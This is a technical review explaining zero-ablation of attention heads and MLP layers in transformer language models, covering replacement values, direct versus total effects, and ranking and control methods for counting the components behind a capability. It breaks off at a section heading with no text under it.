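# Zero-ablation of attention and MLP layers: counting the components behind a capability, and how the count changes with model size

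## Transformer components and what removing one measures

Zero-ablation is a way to find which parts of a trained neural network an ability depends on. A researcher sets the output of one part to zero, runs the network on a test, and records how far the score falls. Repeating this for each part gives a profile of the ability across the network, which the researcher can use to count the parts involved. For example, eight parts might account for most of the drop in score. The networks studied here are transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

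The number of components behind an ability affects how hard a model is to understand. A person can study, monitor or edit an ability that depends on a handful of components, but large models have thousands, and an ability that depends on hundreds of them is much harder to analyze.

### The residual stream

For every token position a transformer holds a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which comes from a lookup table, and then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer), which works on one position at a time. Neither layer overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues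 (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before block $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the output of the block's attention layer, and $m_\ell$ is the output of its MLP layer. After the last block, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

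When the attention layer's whole output $a_\ell$ is set to zero, the residual stream passes the layer unchanged, which is equivalent to skipping the layer. The same holds for an MLP layer.

The MLP layer of the same block normally takes in the stream after the attention layer has added to it, so removing the attention layer's output changes the MLP layer's input and therefore $m_\ell$. Every later term in the sum changes too. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, argues that although the stream is a plain sum of contributions, each contribution depends non-linearly on the ones before it, so a change in the middle has no simple, predictable effect on the final result. A researcher therefore has to rerun the model to measure an ablation, because subtracting one term from a stored run would leave the later terms unchanged.

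### Attention heads

An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position up to and including its own. The comparison gives weights that add up to one, which the head uses to average the value vectors from those positions. A matrix then maps the average back to the width of the residual stream.

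In the usual description of a transformer, the layer stacks the averages from all its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single matrix, the output projection. That looks as though it mixes the heads beyond recovery, but Elhage and colleagues show that it does not. Cut the projection matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes a sum:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \dots$$

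where $r^j$ is the average from head $j$. Each head therefore adds its own vector to the stream, and *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) writes the stream in just this way, with a separate term for every head. To remove one head, a researcher sets $r^j$ to zero before the projection. Zeroing a slice of the layer's output after the projection does something else entirely, since every number there is already a total over all the heads. There is also a small trap in models whose output projection has a bias, a constant vector added at the end: zeroing every head leaves the bias in place, while zeroing the layer's output removes it too.

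In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced this design in *GQA* (2023) to speed up text generation, and *HydraHead* (2026) describes it as the predominant choice in modern large models. Zeroing the output of one query head leaves the rest of its group working, but damaging the shared keys or values affects the whole group.

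"Component" can mean an attention layer, an MLP layer or a single attention head, and the choice greatly affects the count. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, which makes 24 attention and MLP layers, or 144 heads. GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks with 25 heads each, which makes 96 layers, or 1,200 heads. The larger model therefore has four times as many layers but more than eight times as many heads.

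### Layer normalisation

Most current models do not feed the raw stream into a layer. They first rescale it, so that its size stays steady however much the earlier layers have added. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

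A common variant, RMSNorm, leaves out the mean and the shift. The model normalises once more just before the unembedding.

Because the final stream is divided by $\sigma$, removing one component changes how much the others contribute to the logits. Suppose the stream's standard deviation is 10, and would be 8 without one MLP layer. Removing that layer makes every other contribution count for 10/8, or 1.25 times, as much, even if no other component's output changes. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that each component affects almost every later one through this scale. They also found that trained models hardly need the scale to vary. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed number throughout GPT-2, one normalisation at a time with some further training in between, and the prediction loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.1 on a filtered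 test set, depending on the model's size. But ablation studies generally use ordinary models, where the measured effect of removing a component includes this rescaling.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some architectures also normalise a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. In these architectures, the output must be set to zero after that normalisation, or a learned shift could still reach the stream.

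### The effect of a component

Write $S$ for the model's score on some task. The effect of a component $c$ is the score of the intact model minus the score with $c$ removed:

$$E(c) = S_{\text{intact}} - S_{\text{without } c}$$

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly when intact and 48% with a certain attention layer zeroed, that layer's effect is 12 percentage points. If zeroing another layer raises the score to 61%, that layer's effect is −1 point. Many papers subtract the other way round, which reverses the sign. The score also varies between papers and may be accuracy, a translation metric, or the logit of the right answer. Zero is only one of several values that can replace the layer's output.

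Removing components can't lower a score much if the intact model already scores near chance. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) zeroed growing numbers of attention heads and MLP layers in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on two medical vocabulary tasks. When the model had to pick a term's definition from five options, removing the 20 top-ranked components lowered its score from 76% to chance (20%), while removing random components lowered it gradually. When the model had to decide whether a word was jargon, both kinds of removal produced only shallow declines. Keng and Sun conclude that the definition task relies on a few specialised components and the jargon task on many. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is doubtful because the intact model scored only 58.8% on the jargon task, where guessing gives 50%. With less than nine points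 to lose, the decline would have been shallow however many components the task relied on.

### Necessity and sufficiency

If removing a component greatly reduces performance, the component is necessary, but it may not be sufficient, meaning able to do the task with the rest of the model corrupted. A component can have either property without the other.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) took an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer and zeroed the heads of its encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those improved it. The largest loss was 0.53 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from a starting score of 36.05, so almost no head was necessary. They then removed every head in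 a layer except the best one. This also did little harm in most layers, but it lowered BLEU by 13.56 points in the last layer where the decoder, the half that produces the French, attends to the English sentence. In most layers, then, one head was enough for that layer while the other layers were intact. Corrupting the whole rest of the model is a much harsher test.

Redundancy is the likely reason, and it affects any count. If each of five heads can supply the answer alone, removing any one of them leaves the ability intact, so no head has an effect when removed individually. Keeping any one of the five preserves the ability, so one head is sufficient. Breaking the ability requires removing all five. Zero, one and five are therefore all correct counts of the heads this ability uses in the same model, depending on which of these is measured.

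### Direct and total effect

A component's output can affect the answer by two routes. It passes directly through the residual stream to the unembedding, where it raises some logits and lowers others. It also changes the input to later layers, and so their output. The direct effect includes only the first route, while the total effect includes both. Zero-ablation measures the total effect because the later layers are computed from the residual stream without the removed component's output.

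To get the direct effect, a researcher runs the intact model, takes the final stream $r$, subtracts the component's output $c$ there, and compares the logits:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{LN}(r)\,W_U - \mathrm{LN}(r-c)\,W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Many researchers use a shortcut that keeps $\sigma$ at its value from the intact run. In GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues found, the shortcut misses the true direct effect of a head by about half its size on average.

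Either effect can be much larger than the other. An early head may add nothing useful to the logits itself but supply a fact that a later head copies into the answer, so its direct effect is near zero and its total effect is large. In contrast, if a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, but a later layer adds 2 more than usual when that head is removed, the direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 1.

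In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the total and direct effects of ablating each attention layer and MLP layer in a 7-billion-parameter model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a certain athlete plays, and replaced each layer's output with outputs from other prompts instead of zeros. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect because later layers made up part of the loss, a response known as self-repair. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation removes a layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects.

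A study's findings depend on which effect it measures. Keng and Sun acknowledge that they ranked components by direct contribution alone. Such a ranking can miss early components that later ones depend on. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied an attention head that helps a model continue sequences, turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" or item 6 into item 7. Measured by direct effect, 38% of the head's benefit to the model's predictions came on text that called for the next item in a sequence. The share was 27% by total effect and 6.5% by the effect through later components alone. On each of 64 prompts containing numbered lists, this head had the largest direct effect of any head, which Gould and colleagues take to show that it is necessary for the task. This is strong evidence that the head performs the task in the intact model. But direct effect doesn't show whether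 other heads would compensate if this one were removed, so necessity has to be judged by total effect.

### From pruning to counting

The first experiments of this sort aimed to make models smaller. Michel and colleagues found that most heads could be removed individually with little effect. They then removed heads together from across the model, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model, and 40% in BERT, a language model from Google, before quality suffered noticeably. Beyond that, quality dropped sharply, so far fewer heads could be removed together than the individual tests suggested.

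Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned much further in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model and lost 0.15 BLEU. On film and television subtitles, which are simpler text, they removed 44 and lost 0.25 BLEU. The heads with a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject, were pruned last. But they kept training the encoder while they pruned, so the surviving heads could take over work from the others. Their result therefore shows how few heads a model can learn to manage with. Michel and colleagues did no retraining, so they measured how many heads the model already relied on, which is what zero-ablation measures.

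Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, turned the matter into a count. They gave GPT-2 small sentences about a nurse and a farmer in which "she" could refer to either, and measured how far the model's preferred ending shifted when "she" became "he". Then they left the sentence alone and gave selected heads the attention weights that they would have had with the other pronoun. Ten heads out of 144 were enough to match the shift from changing all 144. That does not make the other 134 idle. Many heads pushed the opposite way, so the figure for the full set is what remains after some cancelling. (Vig and colleagues call the influence that passes through a head its "indirect effect". Later layers are free to respond to the change, so in the terms used above it is closer to a total effect.)

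They saw the same concentration in every size of GPT-2 they tried, but the number of heads could be small in every model and still change with model size. In a simplified model of attention, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that roughly one head per hidden feature of the data is needed and the rest can be removed. If real models behaved this way, the number of heads needed would grow with the complexity of the task, and adding more heads would only add spares. But real models may just as well use extra components to divide the same work more finely.

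When comparing models of different sizes, we therefore need to ask whether a capability in the larger model depends on more components, a larger share of them, or neither. The number and the share can change in different directions. Suppose a capability depends on 6 of the 24 attention and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, or 25%. If it depends on 12 of the 96 in GPT-2 XL, the number doubles but the share halves to 12.5%. If it depends on 24 of the 96, the number quadruples and the share stays at 25%. If it depends on 6 of the 96, the number stays the same and the share falls to 6.25%.

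## Choosing what replaces a removed component

The layers after a removed component still read from the residual stream, so the researcher has to choose what replaces the component's output. The options include zero, the component's average output, its output on some other text, and a constant tuned to do as little damage as possible. The choice changes the size of the measured effects and often their ranking, so it can change how many components count as important.

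### Four replacements

Write $c(x)$ for a component's output on input $x$, and $v$ for the value that takes its place. Zero-ablation uses

$$v = 0$$

on every input. Mean-ablation uses the component's average output over a reference dataset $D$:

$$v = \mu = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\,[c(x')]$$

To compute $\mu$, the researcher runs the intact model on the reference data and averages the component's output, usually separately for each token position. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, used 20,000 prompts of unequal length. Only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so an average there comes from very few prompts and can reveal which one the model is processing. They therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

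Resampling uses the component's output on another input, drawn at random:

$$v = c(x'), \qquad x' \sim D$$

One draw gives a noisy effect, so researchers repeat the draw and average the results. In a more careful version, often called counterfactual patching, the other input is an edited copy $\pi(x)$ of the original, so that $v = c(\pi(x))$. Suppose the prompt says that Mary and John went to the store and Mary gave the apple to someone, and the model should answer "John". The edited copy has other names in the same places, so the replacement fits the rest of the sentence but lacks the information that the task needs. Li and Janson cite two methodological studies that recommend this version, by Zhang and Nanda and by Heimersheim and Nanda. However, someone has to devise the edit for each task, which is easy for a sentence template and may be impossible for a broad ability. The edit also removes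 only part of what the component passes on, because $v$ still depends on $x$.

Li and Janson propose a fourth replacement, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that leaves the model's predictions closest to what they were:

$$v = a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, c \leftarrow a),\; M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $M(x;\, c \leftarrow a)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so the researcher starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model behind a task, training ran for up to 1,000 steps per component and stopped early after 150 steps without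 improvement on held-out data.

No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss with the output fixed at $a$, so that $a^*$ minimizes $g$. If the replacement is drawn at random, independently of the input, its expected loss is the average of $g(a)$ over the draws, which can't be lower than the minimum, $g(a^*)$. This covers zero and the mean, which are single values of $a$, and resampling, which is a random draw. It doesn't cover counterfactual patching, where the replacement depends on the input.

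### Why zero can overstate a component's importance

Take a component that outputs a single number, and suppose that this number is 9, 10 or 11 depending on the input. The mean is 10. Zeroing the component moves its output by 9, 10 or 11, while mean-ablation moves it by 1 at most. For any constant replacement, the average squared shift splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c(x) - v \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu - v \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert c(x) - \mu \rVert^2$$

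This equals $100 + \tfrac{2}{3}$ when $v = 0$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}$ when $v = \mu$. More than 99% of the shift from zeroing therefore comes from removing the constant 10, which carries no information about the input. The remainder, under 1%, comes from removing the variation, which carries all of the component's information.

A constant like this acts as a bias. The later layers learned their weights with it present on every training input. Suppose a later neuron computes $\max(0,\, 8 - c)$. On normal inputs $c$ never falls below 9, so the neuron always outputs 0 and the model hasn't learned to use any other value. Zeroing the component makes the neuron output 8 on every input. The resulting damage comes from an internal state that the model never had in training, which researchers call off-distribution.

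Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. It can delete information that the later layers need, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. In their example, a classifier has two inputs, two labels, and one component that distinguishes the inputs. If the later layers only lose the component's information, the model should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If they instead receive the component's output on the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss is infinite. The second replacement deletes no more information than the first, so the extra loss comes from spoofing. Resampling can cause spoofing even though it inserts only values that the component really produces.

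Mean-ablation can also replace a component's output with a value the component never produces. For example, if a component outputs −10 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half, its mean output is zero, so mean-ablation is the same as zero-ablation.

Zero would be a natural replacement in a model trained with dropout on whole components. Dropout sets random parts of a network to zero at each training step, so such a model would learn to treat zero as missing information. But Li and Janson point out that this training also rewards the model for spreading each computation over many components, since any of them might be missing. The measured effects of ablation would be more accurate, but the model would be more redundant.

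### How much the choice changes in practice

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, compared zero and the mean as replacement values while cutting GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs for a given task. Working from the last layer to the first, their procedure replaces each attention head, and optionally each MLP layer, and measures how much further the predictions move from those of the original model. If the change is below a threshold, the procedure removes the component permanently. One task was to complete a three-letter acronym, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer".

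With mean-ablation, the model still reached 100% accuracy with only 2 of its 144 heads and all of its MLP layers, which made it 33% smaller, not counting the embedding tables. When MLP layers could be removed too, 3 heads and 6 MLP layers were enough for 83.6% accuracy. With zero-ablation, the model could shrink by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed, and repeated runs at the same threshold gave inconsistent results. Heads hold a third of the non-embedding parameters, so if the whole 20% came from heads, about 58 of them would remain, compared with 2 under mean-ablation.

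The gap is huge, and the procedure probably widens it. Each component stays removed while the next is tested, so the missing constants accumulate. After a hundred heads are removed, the residual stream has lost a hundred constants, whereas zeroing one component at a time removes only one. The result is therefore a strong reason for caution about zeroing many components together, and a weaker one for caution about rankings based on single removals.

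Li and Janson replaced the outputs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers one at a time and measured the rise in loss on prompts like the one about Mary and John. Under zero-ablation, they left the output at the first token position unchanged, because that position holds the same padding token in every prompt and heads often attend to it when no other token is relevant.

| Replacement | Average effect | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this effect (median component) |
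|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual patching | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, the loss from zeroing was about nine times the loss from the best constant. Since the best constant removes just as much information, Li and Janson attribute the difference entirely to spoofing. Optimal ablation produces the lowest effects by construction, so its low effects are not evidence in its favour. The rank correlations are more informative. Optimal ablation ranked the components in nearly the same order as counterfactual patching did, while zero-ablation ranked them rather differently. Counterfactual patching is not ground truth, but Li and Janson have a reasonable case for using it as the standard, because the edited prompts share most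 of their words with the originals and so the replacements rarely conflict with the rest of the model.

For counting, the order and spread of the effects matter more than their size. If zeroing made every effect nine times larger, the number of components that account for 80% of the total would stay the same. If zeroing inflates some effects by a larger factor than others, the count can rise or fall. Suppose mean-ablation gives three components effects of 8, 1 and 1, so the first alone accounts for 80%. If zeroing adds 4 to each, the effects become 12, 5 and 5, and the count rises to three. Now suppose mean-ablation gives four components effects of 3, 3, 3 and 1, so the count is three. If the first component also supplies a large bias, and zeroing therefore adds 40 to its effect alone, the count falls to one.

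Another experiment by Li and Janson shows the same kind of change in a profile's shape. It used GPT-2 XL and an established method for finding where a model recalls facts. The method corrupts the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restores the intact output of a few layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability comes back. When the subject was corrupted with random noise, as in earlier work, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the probability, and windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. When the subject was replaced with an optimised constant, the best window recovered 42.6% and those middle windows averaged only 1.7%. Recall therefore looked spread over many layers with the noise, but concentrated in a few with the constant. The experiment restores components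 instead of removing them, so the figures don't carry over to zero-ablation, but a study counting layers would have reached different conclusions from the two versions.

The choice between the mean and resampling seems to matter less. Gould and colleagues, who did not try zero, used the mean for the figures on their sequence-continuing head. With resampling, the share of the head's benefit that came from such sequences fell from 38% to 33% by direct effect and rose from 27% to 30% by total effect. These differences are small, but they come from one head in one model, Pythia-1.4B, and a share would not show any inflation that affected all the head's functions equally.

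Optimal ablation needs new training for every new set of removals, because the best constant for a component depends on the task and on which other components are missing. Li and Janson acknowledge that a trained constant could activate a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. That argument is not very convincing, because Michel and colleagues could remove many heads without much loss in performance.

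### Placing replacements on a dose scale

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put replacement values, including zero and the mean, on one axis to compare how far each is from normal. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons (single units inside MLP layers) that carried more than half of the model's verdict.

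Let $a(x)$ be such a neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(a(x) + a(x'))$ and their contrast is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. A replacement $v$ then has the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its own value. At $\lambda = 0$ its value is the midpoint of the pair, which is the same for true and false. At $\lambda = -1$ it takes its partner's value. Doses between −1 and 1 are within the pair's natural range.

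Suppose the neuron's activation is 11 on the true statement and 9 on the false one. Replacing it with the mean, 10, gives a dose of 0 on both. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of $2 \times 10 / (-2) = -10$ on the true statement and +10 on the false one, because the contrast changes sign. In both cases, zero is on the "false" side of the midpoint and ten times as far from it as either actual activation. The later layers therefore receive a much stronger signal of falsehood than either statement produces, although the aim was to give them no signal.

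In general, zero lands at $2m/\Delta$, which is neutral only if the midpoint $m$ is zero. Ahmad and colleagues observe that the activations of neurons specialised for a task are rarely centred on zero. The formula also implies that zero falls outside the natural range whenever the two activations have the same sign, and furthest outside when they are large and close together.

The mean does better on average but not on every pair. If half of the reference statements are true, the average dose is 0. If three quarters are true, the average dose on true statements is +0.5, so half of the signal survives the ablation. Because the formula divides by the contrast, even a balanced mean can produce large doses for pairs with nearly equal activations. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value, about five times the distance to the edge of the natural range.

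Resampling from a balanced set of statements is about equally likely to draw a statement of the same kind or the opposite kind. The same kind gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, and the opposite kind gives a dose near −1, which is a full swap. The average dose is therefore near zero, but few individual doses are. The variance of the dose would be 1 if every draw landed exactly on +1 or −1, and it was between 1.35 and 2.48 for the neurons measured. If a neuron is usually near zero on general text, resampling from that text instead of from the task gives much the same dose as zeroing, with noise added.

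The scale needs matched pairs and a component that outputs one number. An attention layer's output is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which may be close to normal in some directions and far from it in others, so it has no single dose. With more than two possible answers, the dose also depends on which later component reads the value. So the scale can't correct an ablation study of whole layers, but it does explain why the same replacement can be mild for one component and violent for another. (Ahmad and colleagues developed it mainly to study how later neurons compensate for a removed one.)

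### What speaks for zero

Zero-ablation still has advantages for comparing models. It needs no reference data, so two research groups who zero the same layer perform the same experiment, while two groups who use means may have averaged over different text. It involves no random draws and no training that might work better in one model than in another. In every model, it means that the component adds nothing to the residual stream. Mean-ablation instead leaves a bias in the component's place, as García-Carrasco and colleagues note. If the question is what the model could do without a certain layer, the layer's constant output is part of what the model would lose.

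A mean over task prompts can also hide a component that the task needs. For example, a head might have the same output on every acronym prompt, and that output might cause later layers to produce a capital letter. Mean-ablation would replace the output with an identical one, so the head's measured effect would be zero. Something like this may have happened in the acronym experiment. The cut-down models that kept all their MLP layers contained on average only 20% of the heads that an earlier manual study had identified, and García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that a mean can replace some of the missing heads. Using a mean over general text would show that the head matters, but it would also bring back some of the off-distribution damage, since the head's average output on general text may be far from its output on acronyms.

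However, zeroing can disturb models of different sizes by different amounts. If components in larger models have larger constant outputs relative to their variation, zeroing will exaggerate their effects more, and a comparison across sizes will partly measure that difference in constant outputs. Zero-ablation is a defensible main method for such a comparison, but it needs a check for this effect.

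### Reporting a second replacement

Mean-ablation is usually the best second method, because it needs only one extra pass to collect the averages and one more round of removals. Counterfactual patching is better where the task allows matched prompts. Resampling also works if the report gives the number of draws and the spread between them. With any of these methods, the component, task, score and counting rule should stay the same as under zero-ablation, so that only the replacement differs.

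A useful report gives the two counts side by side, along with the rank correlation between the two sets of effects. It might say, "Seven of 24 layers account for 80% of the total effect under zero-ablation, and five do under mean-ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.8." It should also name the components whose rank changed most. A layer that ranks first under zero-ablation and near the bottom under mean-ablation probably contributes a bias. The ratio $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 / \mathbb{E}\,\lVert c(x)\rVert^2$, the constant part's share of the output, helps to confirm this. It is above 0.99 in the example with 9, 10 and 11, and 0 for a component with no constant part. The report should also describe the reference data, including the number of examples, whether they came from the task or from general text, and how evenly they covered the possible answers.

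A comparison across model sizes has to check in every model whether the two replacements agree. Agreement takes the least compute to establish in the smallest model, but it is weak evidence of agreement in the largest, whose constant outputs may be quite different. If repeating every removal in the largest model takes too much compute, a researcher can repeat the removals for the top-ranked components and a random sample of the rest. If the count rises with model size under one replacement and falls under the other, the data do not support a claim that it rises or falls with size, and the report should give both trends.

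## Running the ablations and ranking the components

After choosing a replacement value, a researcher can measure every component's effect and rank the components by it. Several mistakes can go unnoticed because the code still runs normally and the ranking looks plausible. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited this procedure on GPT-2 small and found problems with where the code removed the heads, with the score, and with the claim that the top heads served one task.

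### The unit

The number of runs depends on which unit is ablated. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, so ablating every layer once takes 64 runs. Ablating every query head takes 1,024 runs, and ablating every key-value head takes 256, because four query heads share each one. Each sweep also needs one run of the intact model. A sweep over heads leaves out the MLP layers unless the researcher adds them as 32 more units, as Keng and Sun did.

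Researchers remove a key-value head by setting its value vectors to zero. Every query head that shares it then averages zeros and outputs zero. Zeroing the keys instead gives every position the same attention score, so the query heads attend evenly to all the text so far and still output the average of the value vectors.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ranked heads in six models with grouped-query attention and sometimes found several heads for one task in the same group. They suggest that these heads draw on the same keys and values. Three heads in the same group count as three query heads but only one key-value head.

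### The score

Huang gave GPT-2 small two tasks. In the copying task, the prompt lists four common words, then a full stop, then the first three words again, and the model should produce the fourth. In the addition task, the model adds two numbers between 1 and 20. The intact model got 99.5% of 200 copying prompts right and none of the 200 sums, so ablation could not lower its addition score. Copying accuracy can show a large loss, but ablating a head can also make the model much less confident without changing its accuracy, as long as the right word remains the most likely one.

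Huang therefore scored the model by the log probability of the right answer:

$$S = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is token $t$ of the answer. The model receives the right answer's earlier tokens, $y_{<t}$, instead of its own guesses, so one forward pass scores the whole answer. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. The intact model averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on the sums. A log probability of −0.83 corresponds to a probability of 0.44 for the right word. If removing a component lowers the log probability by 0.4 nats, the probability falls to 0.29. That could easily still be the highest probability in the vocabulary, in which case accuracy would not change.

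Log probability can mislead because it falls whenever an ablation makes the model's predictions less confident in general, even if it damages nothing specific to the task. The difference between the logits of the right answer and a particular wrong answer is less sensitive to this, but it requires a suitable wrong answer for every prompt.

### Where the removal happens

A researcher removes a head with a hook, a small function that changes the values passing through the model during a run. The hook has to act on the input of the output projection, at every token position. A hook on the output of the whole attention layer acts too late, because the projection has already combined the heads.

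Huang found this same mistake in existing, unaudited code. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's final output and treated the result as the removal of one head. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects it gave were almost uncorrelated with those from the correct method (r = 0.057), and the two methods' top-five lists shared no heads. Two random lists of five would share 0.17 heads on average, so the faulty ranking was about as informative as guessing. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again shared no heads.

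The mistake is not visible in the output, because zeroing an arbitrary slice also lowers the score, by an amount that varies between slices. Huang's code therefore runs tests before the experiment starts. They check that the hook zeroes the chosen head's slice of the projection's input and changes nothing else there, and that removing the hook restores the model's original output exactly.

### Held-out prompts and matched controls

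The top components in a ranking are there partly by chance. If the measured effects of 144 heads were pure noise, the five highest would still average about two standard deviations above zero. Huang split the copying prompts in half before measuring any effects, picked the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and tested them on the other.

The five were heads 0, 7 and 10 of layer 0, head 3 of layer 1 and head 0 of layer 11, with layers and heads numbered from 0. Removing one of them worsened performance on the held-out half by 0.412 nats on average. The rankings of all 144 heads were nearly the same on the two halves (rank correlation 0.974), so luck had little effect on the ranking here. But the prompts all followed one template, and a more varied benchmark would probably give a less stable ranking.

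To judge whether the selected heads' effect of 0.412 nats was large, Huang compared it with the effects of 1,000 random sets of five heads. These averaged 0.029 nats, with 90% of the sets between −0.033 and 0.113. Because three of the five selected heads were in layer 0, where removing any head might do more damage, Huang also drew 1,000 sets that excluded the selected heads but had the same number of heads from each layer. These averaged 0.051 nats. None of the 2,000 sets had as large an effect as the selected heads, which gives p = 0.001 for each comparison.

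These controls needed no additional runs because the sweep had already measured every head. Removing five heads together is a different experiment, so its controls must also remove random sets of heads together.

Huang then tested whether the five heads were specific to copying. Removing them did 0.139 nats more damage on copying than on the sums, which implies average damage of 0.273 nats on the sums. About two thirds of the damage on copying therefore also appeared on an unrelated task. About 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result, and the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, however, the selected heads passed this test, with a difference of 0.492 nats compared with 0.023 for random sets (p = 0.001).

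So the GPT-2 heads do affect copying, but there is no good evidence that they specialize in it. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where Bair and colleagues often found heads whose removal damages many tasks at once. The sums were also a poor comparison task. GPT-2 small can't add, so a lower log probability for the right sum may reflect general disturbance but can't be evidence that another ability suffered. A task the model does moderately well would be a better test.

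Keng and Sun also removed components individually and compared them with ten random ones. On their definition task, removing head 24 of layer 17 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 6.49 points (97 of 1,495 questions), while removing the most damaging random component lowered it by 0.20 points (three questions). On the task of recognising jargon, the ranking for a version of the model with further training on medical text missed the components that mattered most when removed individually. Removing any one of the top-ranked components lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points, while removing one of the ten random components lowered it by 1.10.

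### Sweeps and greedy search

The simplest ranking method is a single sweep, which removes each component once. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), replacing every component in turn takes on the order of $nk$ forward passes for $n$ prompts and $k$ components. This takes little compute for a small model, and Huang's whole pipeline ran in 199 seconds on a laptop-class processor. A sweep takes much more compute when the model has to write long answers. Bair and colleagues tested maths ability on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, so a sweep over the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B requires the model to write 102,400 solutions.

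A sweep measures each head with all the others in place, so the five heads with the largest individual effects may not be the five that do the most damage when removed together. Redundant heads, for instance, may have no effect individually. Greedy search partly solves this by removing the head with the largest effect, repeating the sweep on the remaining heads with that one already missing, and so on. Each step takes about $N$ runs, so finding five heads takes about $5 \times 1{,}024 = 5{,}120$ runs. Greedy search can still miss a pair of heads if neither has an effect until both are gone, because it selects each head by the effect of removing that head alone.

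### Regression on joint removals

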